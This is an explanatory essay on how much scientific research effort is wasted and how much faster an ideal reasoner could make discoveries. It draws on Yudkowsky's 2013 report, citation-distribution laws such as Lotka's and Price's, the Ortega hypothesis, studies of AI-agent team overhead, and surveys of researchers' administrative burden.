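# Wasted effort in scientific research, and how much faster an ideal reasoner could make discoveries

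## What is the claim, and what counts as wasted research effort?

Only part of research effort, meaning the hours, money and equipment that people put into science, leads to discoveries. Scientists spend much of their time on grant applications, reviewing and administration. Some studies have faults that make their results unusable, some projects fail, and some questions turn out to matter to nobody. Only a small part of the effort leads to a key insight, a result that much later work depends on. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if people make discoveries while most of their effort goes elsewhere, a reasoner free of human limits could make the same discoveries many times faster. Critics answer that much of the apparent waste was a necessary part of finding the answers, and that better reasoning would not shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

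### The argument of 2013

The fullest early version of the claim is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of the report concerns the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. In one short section, Yudkowsky asks the narrower question of how much computing power an AI would need to compete with the whole human species at science and technology.

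The tempting answer is a multiplication. Take seven billion people, each with 10¹¹ neurons, a thousand synapses to a neuron, and about a hundred firings a second, and the product is roughly 10²⁶ operations a second. Yudkowsky thinks this figure far too high as a measure of what humanity can bring to bear on a scientific problem. John von Neumann, he points out, had a brain not visibly much larger than anyone else's. So 10²⁶ operations a second ought to be worth at least seven billion von Neumanns who can read each other's minds, and civilisation does not perform like that. He lists seven places where the difference might go:

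- People communicate by speech and other slow channels. A listener has to rebuild each thought from words, so a good deal of thinking happens twice.
- Some professionals may never produce anything important for their field. (Yudkowsky puts this only as a possibility.)
- Schooling takes many years, and mostly repeats in each new head what other heads have already learned. A program needs only copying.
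- Scientists do not work twenty-four hours a day.
- In the hours that they do work, they do many things besides their scientific problem.
- Even while a scientist is thinking about the problem, part of the brain is busy with something else.
- Scientific bureaucracy throws away useful contributions, and steers able people towards problems that anyone could predict would matter less.

He adds that most people are not scientists or engineers, and that few scientists and engineers work on the problems that a self-improving AI would care about.

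Yudkowsky then uses chess to examine the quality of the thinking itself. Garry Kasparov held his own against IBM's Deep Blue while looking at perhaps two moves a second. Yudkowsky gives the machine two billion (IBM's own figure for the 1997 version was 200 million positions). He counts this in the brain's favour, inferring that Kasparov must have drawn on large areas of cortex that evolved for other purposes. But a later program, Deep Rybka 3.0, played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second. By the same rough count that gave 10²⁶ for the species, one brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, some 3.6 million times as many as Rybka had, so most of Kasparov's brainpower was evidently not contributing to his chess.

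It would be a mistake to apply that 3.6 million to science. A synapse firing and a processor operation are different units. Chess has fixed rules and quick results, and the operation count leaves out the decades of human work on searching chess positions that went into Rybka's code. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the number to science either. He places scientists, in their moments of peak insight, somewhere between Kasparov losing to Rybka and Kasparov losing at multiplication to a pocket calculator. He asserts this without evidence from any scientist's performance, and it implies that the brain is at least as poorly suited to science as to chess.

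He concludes that civilisation's effective computing power on the problems that matter here may be "within easy range of what a moderately well-funded project could simply buy". He suspects the true figure is "quite low".

The word "suspect" suits the whole passage, which lists seven possible sources of loss but gives almost no measured values. Only the hours not worked get even a rough size, "a small integer factor". The other six are described as "substantial" or "significant", or given no size at all.

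One of the blanks had an early entry. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described how he had kept track of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, having found no study of the kind in the literature. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, instructing an assistant how to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two of the experimenters had measured noise in the same way, and he needed several hours of calculation to make the results comparable and a few seconds to see what they meant. The sample was one man, who hoped that he was not typical. Nor was the 85% waste in any ordinary sense, since without the plotting he would have had nothing to look at. It was routine work, the kind of task that supports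 research without answering its questions, and Licklider's point was that a machine could do it. (The same number turns up in *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search* as an estimate of how much biomedical research goes to waste. That is a coincidence: the two figures measure quite different things.)

### Overlapping factors

Suppose someone guessed the other missing values instead of measuring them. If they set each of seven factors at a modest one half, the product would be 1/128, and civilisation would appear to run at less than 1% of its capacity.

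The losses also overlap, although multiplying them assumes that they are separate. A bureaucracy that steers people towards minor problems is one reason why some professionals produce nothing important. All of those professionals' time is already counted as wasted, so multiplying by a separate factor for bureaucracy counts the hours they lose to committees twice.

The best warning against this comes from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a short essay about forecasting. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets implied 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is stronger than the one Silver had in mind when he estimated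 the odds for the fifth. Each probability must be conditional on passing all the earlier stages. Yudkowsky also observes that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can bring the product as close to zero as they like by listing enough stages. Applying the same rule to research would mean asking what share of their time *productive* scientists spend on their problems, rather than what share the average scientist does.

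Breaking a quantity into steps is not a mistake in itself, and a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, told Yudkowsky that the best forecasters there did it all the time. However much the factors overlap, the useful share of effort cannot be larger than the smallest share in the list, so a single large loss, properly measured, would support much of the argument by itself. Overlap could also make simple multiplication understate the loss. This would happen if the most productive scientists also had the heaviest administrative load, which is at least possible.

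### Would machines escape the same overheads?

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length on the subject, raises a harder objection. As Yudkowsky states it, Hanson's rule is that anyone who names an obstacle for humans should ask why AIs would not face a similar one. Humanity cannot give all its time to research because it has to feed and house itself. Why would AIs not have to spend most of their computing power supporting themselves?

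Yudkowsky answers that a person needs a whole brain even for dull work, whereas an AI could use only the small amount of computing the work requires. Hanson would then ask why many AIs would not compete for such jobs and drive the pay down. Yudkowsky replies that he expects one AI to be well ahead of the others. His reply depends on that expectation, which Hanson disputes.

Since the 2013 exchange, people have built teams of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts step by step, and have measured the overhead of working together. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Compared with a single agent, teamwork added 58% overhead when members worked in isolation, and 515% when they had a coordinator and also talked directly to each other.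 With equal computing budgets, the best teams beat the single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which splits naturally into parallel parts. On a crafting game in which each step depends on the one before, the worst teams did 70% worse than the single agent. In the game's execution traces, one agent researched a recipe that was immediately available, another checked an inventory that every agent could see, and a third did the crafting, the only step needed. Averaged over all the combinations, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

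Larger teams can do much worse. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares teams whose members each hold part of the information with a single agent that has all of it. Pairs lose 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of fifty lose 80% to 100% on the harder tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which efficiency per agent rises at first as a team grows, but returns then diminish as coordination overhead becomes dominant.

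Part of this seems to come from avoidable bad habits. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles, splitting the facts of each puzzle between two copies of a model that could solve it alone. Splitting the facts cut the weakest models' success by roughly half, and the stronger models' by less. When pairs failed, the copies often stated facts that neither half of the puzzle supported, didn't ask their partner the obvious question, or accepted their partner's answer without checking it. Adding four clauses to the instructions recovered about 38% of the loss. The puzzles were artificial and chosen so that splitting them could only hurt, so the results are weak evidence about work too large for one agent.

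Human groups are not a high standard to meet. Yudkowsky cites the 1999 game "Kasparov versus the World", in which over fifty thousand people took part at least once and some five thousand voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, although he had about 10¹⁴ synapses and the World Team had a combined 10¹⁸. The team's members had to talk to each other, since nobody could copy a state of mind to a hundred colleagues and let each of them explore a different variation. According to a footnote, Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online forum, which weakens the example somewhat. In a discussion under the paper's online announcement, *New report*, however, Yudkowsky guesses that teams of up to five people scale almost in proportion to their size, and that the poor returns set in somewhere between five and a hundred people.

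Something like a state of mind can now be copied from one language model to another. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate numbers in a KV-cache, and it then works from these instead of the words. In *Swarm Telepathy*, Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026) trained a small translator that converts one model's cache into a form that a model from a different developer can use without reading the text. Compared with written summaries of the same length, this method was four times as fast and gave 40% higher accuracy on average. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the tests were benchmark questions about documents, which are far simpler than research. Still, the result directly answers Hanson on the first item in Yudkowsky's list.

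Machines reduce some of these losses more than others. They do not sleep, and copying a trained model takes almost no resources compared with training it, so the losses to schooling and rest mostly vanish. Communication delays are smaller but remain. Bureaucracy seems the most likely to persist, since someone or something must still divide the work, check it and decide which results to pass on.

### Waste before the event and after it

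A scientist who spends ten years on a reasonable hypothesis that turns out to be false looks much like one who wastes ten years through poor judgment, at least from the outside. Yudkowsky's "unproductive" professionals could be either. The difference matters for estimating how much faster an ideal reasoner could make discoveries, because a better reasoner can avoid the poor judgment but may still have the bad luck to choose a reasonable hypothesis that is false.

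Medical researchers have done the most work on defining research waste. *Laying the groundwork and designing for trust* ties it to avoidable failures at the various stages of a project: ignorance of earlier work, a badly framed question, the wrong methods, data that others cannot access, and poor reporting. Others sort it into five types, methodological, invisible, negligible, underreported and structural, whose initials spell MINUS. Counting waste requires a stricter definition. *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation*, on trials of electrodes implanted in the brain, counts a trial as waste if its results never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, if the report met fewer than three-quarters of the items on a standard checklist, or if the design had an avoidable flaw. Under this definition, a well-run, well-reported trial of a treatment that does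 not work is not waste. However, the definition is very broad in another respect, because a trial counts as waste if assessors rate its risk of bias as "unclear" on even one point.

Whether a study counts as waste depends as much on when it was designed as on its quality. *Assessment of research waste part 1*, which examines trials of calcium and vitamin D, starts from what investigators could have known when they designed a study. They should have reviewed the literature first, and at some point that literature had already shown which kind of trial was still worth running. The exact point is debatable, and the paper states that no definition of waste is widely accepted and that some subjectivity is unavoidable. It cites two groups of reviewers from Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for medical evidence, who used the same handbook but disagreed on 45 of 156 judgements (29%) about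 the risk of bias.

Avoidable waste is effort that a better-informed or less biased person could have known in advance not to spend. A dead end is any line of work that people give up or that fails to reach its aim. It is *unavoidable* if the attempt was worth making given the evidence available at the time. People cannot use hindsight to tell avoidable waste from unavoidable dead ends, because in hindsight every failure looks like something they should have skipped.

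Counting waste in hindsight can greatly distort the figure. In an invented case, ten compounds look equally promising, exactly one works, and a chemist tests them one at a time. The chemist needs 5.5 tests on average to find the one that works. An auditor might count the 4.5 failed tests and report that 82% of the work was wasted. But none of that waste was avoidable, because no reasoner with the same evidence could have done better on average.

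The ideal reasoner in the speedup argument is therefore an imagined mind that draws every justified conclusion from its evidence and picks the most informative next experiment, but does not already know the answers. In the chemist's position, it would also need 5.5 tests on average, unless the existing evidence gave it a reason to prefer one compound to another. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a footnote, where he describes even a superintelligence's rapid progress as "a long serial depth of parallel efforts, most of which fail".

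### From a share of waste to a speedup

Let E be the total effort and w the share of it that is waste. The useful effort is (1 − w)E. If somebody redirects all of the waste into work as productive as the rest, useful effort becomes E, and if output rises in proportion, it rises by a factor of

E / ((1 − w)E) = 1 / (1 − w).

This factor is an effort speedup, meaning how many times more discovery a given amount of effort yields. Waste of 50% gives a factor of 2, Licklider's 85% would give 6.7, and 95% gives 20. When waste is close to 100%, a small change in it changes the factor greatly, from 50 at 98% to 100 at 99%. Anyone who argues for an enormous speedup therefore needs to know the small useful share precisely, and that share is usually the hardest part to measure. If the reasoner can redirect only a fraction r of the waste w, the factor falls to 1 + rw/(1 − w), which is 10.5 when w is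 95% and r is one half.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose scientists spend half their hours on research and the rest on routine work. Half of the research hours go into sound studies, and a fifth of those hours go into productive lines of research. Then 5% of all hours are useful, so w is 95% and the naive gain is 20-fold.

The first problem is overlap. Suppose that the one-fifth figure came from a survey of all research hours, sound or not, and that unsound studies never lead anywhere. Then all the successes fall in the sound half, so two-fifths of the sound hours succeed rather than one-fifth. The useful share is then 10%, and the gain falls to 10.

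If every sound study that failed had been a good bet, the ideal reasoner can move the other hours into sound studies, but three-fifths of those studies will still fail. Its useful share is then 40% rather than 100%, and the gain is 4. If half of the routine work, such as ordering reagents and writing up results, is also necessary whoever does it, only three-quarters of the hours are free for research, and the gain is 3.

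| Assumptions, added one at a time | Useful share today | Useful share for the ideal reasoner | Effort speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three shares, redirect everything | 5% | 100% | 20 |
| All successes fall within sound studies | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Failures of sound studies were unavoidable | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Half of routine work is necessary | 10% | 30% | 3 |

Once the failures count as unavoidable, the correction for overlap doesn't change the factor, because the success rate of sound work is the same for today's research and the ideal reasoner's and cancels. With the original success rate of one-fifth, the shares would be 5% today and 20% for the ideal reasoner, which is again a factor of 4. In this example, then, whether the gain is modest or spectacular depends almost entirely on how many of the failures somebody could have predicted. If the ideal reasoner could choose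 its sound studies so well that four-fifths of them succeeded, the 4 in the third row would become 8.

These are all gains in effort. Calendar speedup, how many times sooner a discovery arrives, is separate and can be much smaller. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones; nobody could have invented the jet aircraft at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that the company expected its largest gains from discoveries that build on earlier ones. A laboratory that becomes twenty times as productive may end up running twenty lines of research at the old pace. It may also face a bottleneck, a step that limits the overall pace however fast the other steps become, such as an experiment that takes a year. Yudkowsky's half-joking example is a machine that takes over the world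 in four days and complains that, by its own clock, it had to wait twenty thousand years for a delivery of proteins.

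## How few researchers and papers produce the key insights?

Nobody records which hours of research led to a discovery, so there is no direct measurement of the useful share of effort. Papers and citations are easy to count, and people have counted them since the 1920s. Both are spread very unevenly across researchers and papers. But they measure output and influence rather than effort, since someone who wrote a single paper may have spent one summer or forty years on research.

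### Lotka's law and Price's law

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka went through the names under A and B in ten years of *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemistry literature, and found 6,891 chemists with 22,934 entries. He also counted 1,325 physicists in a historical table of outstanding contributions. In both lists the number of authors with x papers fell roughly as the square of x:

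a(x) = C · N / xⁿ, with n ≈ 2

Here N is the number of authors in the field, and a(x) is the number who wrote exactly x papers. The constant C makes the shares add up to one. It equals 6/π², or 0.6079, when n is exactly 2. In a field of 10,000 authors, 6,079 would then write one paper, 1,520 would write two, 675 would write three, and 61 would write ten. About 580 would write more than ten.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a starker rule in 1963. If P(k) is the number of papers by the k most productive authors, then

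P(√N) = ½ · P(N)

In the same field of 10,000, a hundred people would write half of everything.

*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) treats Price's law as a consequence of Lotka's, but the derivation needs a strong assumption. Under the inverse-square law the total number of papers is 0.6079 · N · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m), where m is the output of the most productive author. That sum keeps growing as m grows, so the share of the top hundred depends on how much the record holder wrote:

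| Papers by the most productive author | Total papers | Share by the top 100 of 10,000 authors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31,500 | 19% |
| 346 | 39,100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 45,500 | 38% |
| 6,079 | 56,500 | 50% |

Price's law therefore holds only if somebody wrote about six thousand papers. The most prolific author in Lotka's chemistry data, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, wrote 346.

Real data fit Price's law badly. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, constructed a distribution that obeys the law exactly and found no empirical support for using that distribution as a model of publication. Lotka's law fits better, with reservations. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, point out that Lotka's fit left out chemists with more than 30 entries, who accounted for 17% of the works in chemistry, and physicists with more than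 17, who accounted for 13% of those in physics. He then estimated the exponent from a straight line on a logarithmic plot, a method that statisticians now distrust. The exponent also varies. *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021) reports 2.54 for South Africa, and *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reports 2.84 for artificial intelligence. With an exponent of 2.84, only about a dozen of the 10,000 authors would have exactly ten papers, compared with 61 for an exponent of 2.

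The curve may not be a power law. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) found a lognormal distribution among 26,876 holders of a prestigious Brazilian fellowship. All had at least ten articles, so the sample leaves out the one-paper authors who dominate Lotka's lists. According to the blog Nintil, William Shockley, the co-inventor of the transistor, had found the same shape at two American national laboratories in 1957. A lognormal appears when many independent factors multiply. Shockley proposed that publishing takes about eight separate abilities, so someone 50% better at each would publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸).

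*Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) is close to a full census of Polish scientists, following 152,043 of them from 1992 to 2021. In each six-year period, the top 1% produced about 10% of the output and the top 10% produced almost half. Price would have expected the top 1% of a field of 10,000 authors, or 100 people, to produce 50%. The short periods explain part of the gap, because they give scientists with long careers less time to pull ahead. However, the Polish figures also give extra weight to articles in prestigious journals, which raises the top scientists' share. *Top performers and top journals* (2026), also by Kwiek and Roszka, shows that the most productive tenth dominate those journals in every discipline.

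Influence is more concentrated than output. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, identified 15.2 million people who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published every year, but this group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers and 87.1% of those with more than a thousand citations. Laboratory heads who are named as authors on every paper from their laboratory easily qualify for the group, so these percentages partly reflect who leads teams.

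### The Ortega hypothesis

Influential physics papers draw mostly on the work of a minority of physicists, according to *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, which Nintil quotes at length. The Coles were testing the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's claim that experimental science owes much of its progress to astonishingly mediocre people. They took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked at whom it cited. Physicists at nine leading departments were 21% of the profession and received 60% of the citations. Physicists with at least one award or honour were 26% and received 70%. Papers of minor importance also cited the elite disproportionately. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might train half as many PhDs and advance just as fast.

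The references were less concentrated than the conclusion suggests. Physicists at the nine departments received about three times their share, but 40% of the references in very influential papers still went to people elsewhere. The Coles replied that those people are easy to replace. They argued that plenty of physicists could have done the work in a paper that Murray Gell-Mann cites once, but few could have done Gell-Mann's. On their view, if three leaders cite thirty papers by thirty of a hundred lesser colleagues, the field could do without the other seventy. That may be true, but somebody would have to identify those seventy before they started work.

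The Coles also reported that 80% of the articles in the 1963 *Physical Review* had four citations or fewer in the 1966 Science Citation Index, and that 47% had one or none. The Spectator (1972), covering the study, described the index as an annual compilation, so these counts cover only one year. An article cited four times a year for a decade would have forty citations.

Stephen Cole later gave up the suggestion that science could be smaller. American physics departments hired more and more assistant professors in the 1960s and then cut back, and in 1985 Cole and G. S. Meyer compared the cohorts. If talent had been running out, the large cohorts should have contained a smaller proportion of people whose work others cited, but the proportion hardly changed. About 45% of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations in eleven years, yet hiring more people still produced more good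 physicists. Cole and Meyer wrote that their data did not support the 1972 assumption.

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts made a separate criticism in 1986, arguing that reference lists are badly incomplete. An author who relies on ten earlier papers may cite only a later paper that summarised them, which then gets the credit for all ten. Einstein famously didn't formally cite some of the influences on his early papers. Bibliographies also rarely mention technicians, instrument makers or conversations in corridors. The blog Nintil expects the missing citations to be even more concentrated, though it admits this is a guess, since hardly any biologist who uses PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, still cites the paper that introduced it. Some of the citations that do appear are careless. *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) traced errors in the literature on the Ortega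 hypothesis that authors had copied from one reference list to the next without looking at the original.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff ran the largest test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). They ranked about 868,000 papers from 2003, and the references in them, by citations received, then checked whether the top 1% of papers cite earlier top papers more than ordinary papers do. They do in all four broad fields, most clearly in the life and health sciences. To check that researchers were not just citing whatever was already famous, the team repeated the analysis using only references from 2002, which were too recent for anyone to know how famous they would become, and the result hardly changed.

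This is good evidence that influential papers build on other influential papers, but weaker evidence that they could do without less influential ones. Everyone in a large, busy specialty tends to get many citations, which would create some of the same pattern whatever the quality of the work. Bornmann and colleagues also found that a notable share of the references in top papers are to middling work, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it.

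### Amodei's count for biology

Citation studies rank papers but don't list key insights. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and once worked in biology and neuroscience, gives a rough list for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He estimates that there are "perhaps ~1 of these major discoveries per year" and that together they "arguably drive >50% of progress in biology". Most of his examples are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, and optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire.

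He gives no method for either number. Two sentences later he puts the count at "a few discoveries per decade", which is perhaps a third as many. His list is also loose about what counts as one discovery, with "various kinds of microscopy" as a single entry. The estimate is an experienced person's impression, and his hedges are part of it.

Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He argues that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody had thought promising, so lack of money was not holding them back. Most don't depend on one another, so people could pursue them in parallel. They also often "could have been made" years earlier. If the major discoveries, which account for half of progress, came ten times as fast and the other half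 continued at its present rate, biology as a whole would advance 5.5 times as fast. He expects a larger speedup because he believes most of the other half follows from the major discoveries.

His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which he describes as a part of the bacterial immune system known since the 1980s that took another 25 years to become a gene editor. But in the 1980s biologists had seen only an odd repeating stretch of bacterial DNA. They didn't propose that it was involved in immunity until 2005, and they demonstrated this in 2007. The programmable cutting tool followed in 2012. An ideal reasoner might have shortened the first twenty years, but biologists spent much of that time finding out what the repeats were for.

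### Would more researchers help, or abler ones?

If a fixed share of researchers make key insights, as Cole and Meyer's cohorts imply, then doubling the number of researchers should double the insights. The history of computer chips looks very different. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

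Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. That is a decline of about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which halves research productivity every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms.

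How productive researchers appear depends heavily on whether progress is measured in doublings. One doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip in the early 1970s and adds tens of billions now, so the number of transistors added per researcher would have soared. Economists prefer percentages because steady percentage growth is what raises incomes. Neither measure is obviously right for counting key insights.

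In 2013, Yudkowsky made the broader claim that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He judges that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite vastly more scientists, though he admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor supply some of the missing evidence. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but scientists in one survey rated Nobel-winning work from the 1980s about as important as work from the 1910s.

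How much AI could speed up discovery depends heavily on why adding researchers to a field hasn't sped it up much. Yudkowsky offers two charitable explanations. Problems may get harder about as fast as fields add people, or discoveries may depend on earlier discoveries, so that once the best people are working on the best problems, newcomers have little to do. In either case, a crowd of AIs would do little better than a crowd of scientists.

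In his less charitable explanations, humans are at fault. Max Planck remarked that new truths win when their opponents die, and adding scientists doesn't make the older ones retire sooner. An organisation may have room for only a handful of "heroes", with everyone else sensing that the important roles are taken, though he concedes that this is not overwhelmingly plausible. A few leaders may determine what a field pays attention to. Universities may know how to train people to publish papers but not how to train scientists. He finds these kinds of explanations more plausible than the charitable ones, and they need not apply to AIs.

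His main objection to rising difficulty is that it seems to need a coincidence, since Intel can plan its hiring to keep a steady pace but nobody coordinates physics. A standard model in growth economics, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, produces steady progress without coordination. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers, and let difficulty rise with what people already know, so that the growth rate of A is L/A^β. If L grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at n/β. When technology grows faster than that, difficulty rises faster than the number of researchers and growth slows, and the reverse happens when it grows more slowly. Steady progress from a growing workforce is therefore no reason to prefer the cynical explanations to rising difficulty.

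Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the easy discoveries have run out, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep bringing easy questions. They point to work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who argue that when a great many papers are published, readers turn to those that are already famous and overlook new ideas. If that is right, the less important papers do harm, and publishing fewer of them would help.

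In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied ability and research output by following people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. Ten extra points would correspond to about 29% more papers and 55% more citations, which is a clear advantage within an already exceptional group but far from tenfold. Contestants from poor countries produced 34% fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and received 56% fewer citations. Able researchers are therefore scarce partly because some of the people who could do the work are not employed to do it. The scores may reflect training and enthusiasm as well as talent. The results also may not carry over to biology, because mathematics needs no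 laboratory.

### Are the other papers waste?

Even if only 5% of papers matter, the other 95% were avoidable waste only if somebody could have picked out the 5% beforehand. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence of their papers. Great work tends to come fairly early in a career mainly because that is when people publish most. Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's citations after ten years as Q · p, where Q is specific to each scientist and stays roughly constant for life, and p is luck, drawn for each paper from the same distribution for everyone.

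A funder who could estimate Q would benefit from backing the right researchers, though they would still have to pay for all of those researchers' papers to get the best one, like the chemist who has to test ten equally promising compounds. But Sinatra and colleagues based their predictions on an author's record and when each paper came in the author's career, without reading the papers. Some of what they attribute to luck may be differences in the ideas that a better judge could have seen in advance.

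Major work also builds on minor work. The first description of the CRISPR repeats was a curiosity from a study of one bacterial gene, and nobody could have built the gene-editing tool without it. We can't tell from citations how much minor work is like that, for the reasons the MacRobertses gave.

The waste is easier to see when two or more people make the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton reported in 1961 that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases. Two people or teams made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, four in 17, and five or more in the rest. Price noticed that a game of chance gives similar numbers. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random, on average 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, 184 two, 61 three and 15 four. In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found much the same pattern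 in 579 cases.

In the apple game, 37% of the hands are redundant, and 37% of the apples stay on the tree. Perfect coordination would raise the harvest from 632 apples to 1,000, an effort speedup of about 1.6. Real duplication is less wasteful than that in one respect, since a second independent discovery checks the first. Some apparent duplicates are also less alike than they look. Thomas Kuhn studied the dozen or so people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that no two of them had said quite the same thing.

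Merton also concluded from his cases that discoveries become more or less inevitable once the groundwork exists, so if one person misses a discovery, someone else will soon make it. If so, a faster reasoner could save little time on each discovery beyond what it saved on the groundwork. But a short gap between two discoverers shows only that several people were looking at the same time. In 1900 three botanists announced the laws of heredity within months of one another, and each then learned that Gregor Mendel had published them in 1866.

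## How much research time goes on administration and routine?

Routine work is easier to measure than the value of a paper, because researchers can report in surveys how they spend their weeks. The best-known estimate is that American scientists lose more than 40% of their research time to administration. It comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), in which US funding agencies and universities work together to reduce paperwork. The surveys behind it are large, but people often apply the percentage to the wrong total.

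### The 42% figure

In early 2012 the FDP wrote to 53,428 principal investigators, the scientists who lead federally funded projects. About a quarter replied, and Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, analysed 13,453 of the responses. The survey asked investigators to divide the time they spent on federally funded research into five categories:

| Category | What it covered | Share of time |
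|---|---|---|
| Active research | Reading the literature, designing and running experiments, analysing data, writing up, presenting | 57.7% |
| Proposal preparation | Writing proposals and budgets | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | Buying supplies, supervising budgets, managing staff, complying with regulations | 13.6% |
| Reports | Writing progress and final reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | Applying for approvals, developing protocols, drafting security plans | 5.7% |

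Everything except active research adds up to 42.3%, the same as in the FDP's 2005 survey. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that the figure rose to 44.3% in 2018. That round had more than 11,000 respondents, according to Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*. It seems to be the latest, since COGR, an association of research universities, listed no newer one in its December 2025 *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise*.

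The 42.3% applies only to time spent on federally funded research. In 2012 the investigators spent 49.8% of their working time on research, and 72.8% of that on federal projects. Multiplying these averages gives about 15% of the working week. More than half of this time goes on writing proposals and reports, but the introduction to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) describes it as going on "administrative and regulatory matters" and leaves out the word "federally".

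The surveys also cover only laboratory leaders. Schneider and colleagues excluded responses from postdoctoral researchers, and the FDP did not survey students, though both groups do much of the bench work. In a hypothetical laboratory where the leader loses 42% of the time and four junior colleagues lose 10% each, the whole laboratory loses about 16%.

The survey figures also depend on respondents' memory, which may be unreliable. Most respondents in 2012 agreed that the burden had grown over the previous five or six years, yet the average share they reported was the same as in 2005. Masucci equates the 2018 figure with about 12 hours a week, which implies 27 hours of federally funded research. By the shares reported in 2012, even a 60-hour week would include only 22 hours of such research. Investigators who resent paperwork may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

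Diaries would be more reliable. Licklider's log was a kind of diary, but most of his 85%, such as the hours spent plotting graphs, would count as active research in the FDP's categories. So the two figures measure almost entirely different hours, and the same scientist could lose time in both ways.

### The cost of competing for grants

In March 2012, Australian scientists submitted 3,727 proposals to the National Health and Medical Research Council, the country's main funder of medical research. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of applicants taken soon after the deadline, before anyone knew who had won. The average proposal had taken its team 34 working days. Together, the proposals took an estimated 550 working years, at a salary cost of AU$66 million, or 14% of the scheme's budget.

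The Council funded 731 of the proposals, so applicants as a group spent about 173 working days for every grant awarded. These estimates rely on the memories of a few hundred volunteers. They also leave out the time people spent on proposals they never submitted, and the time of administrative staff and reviewers.

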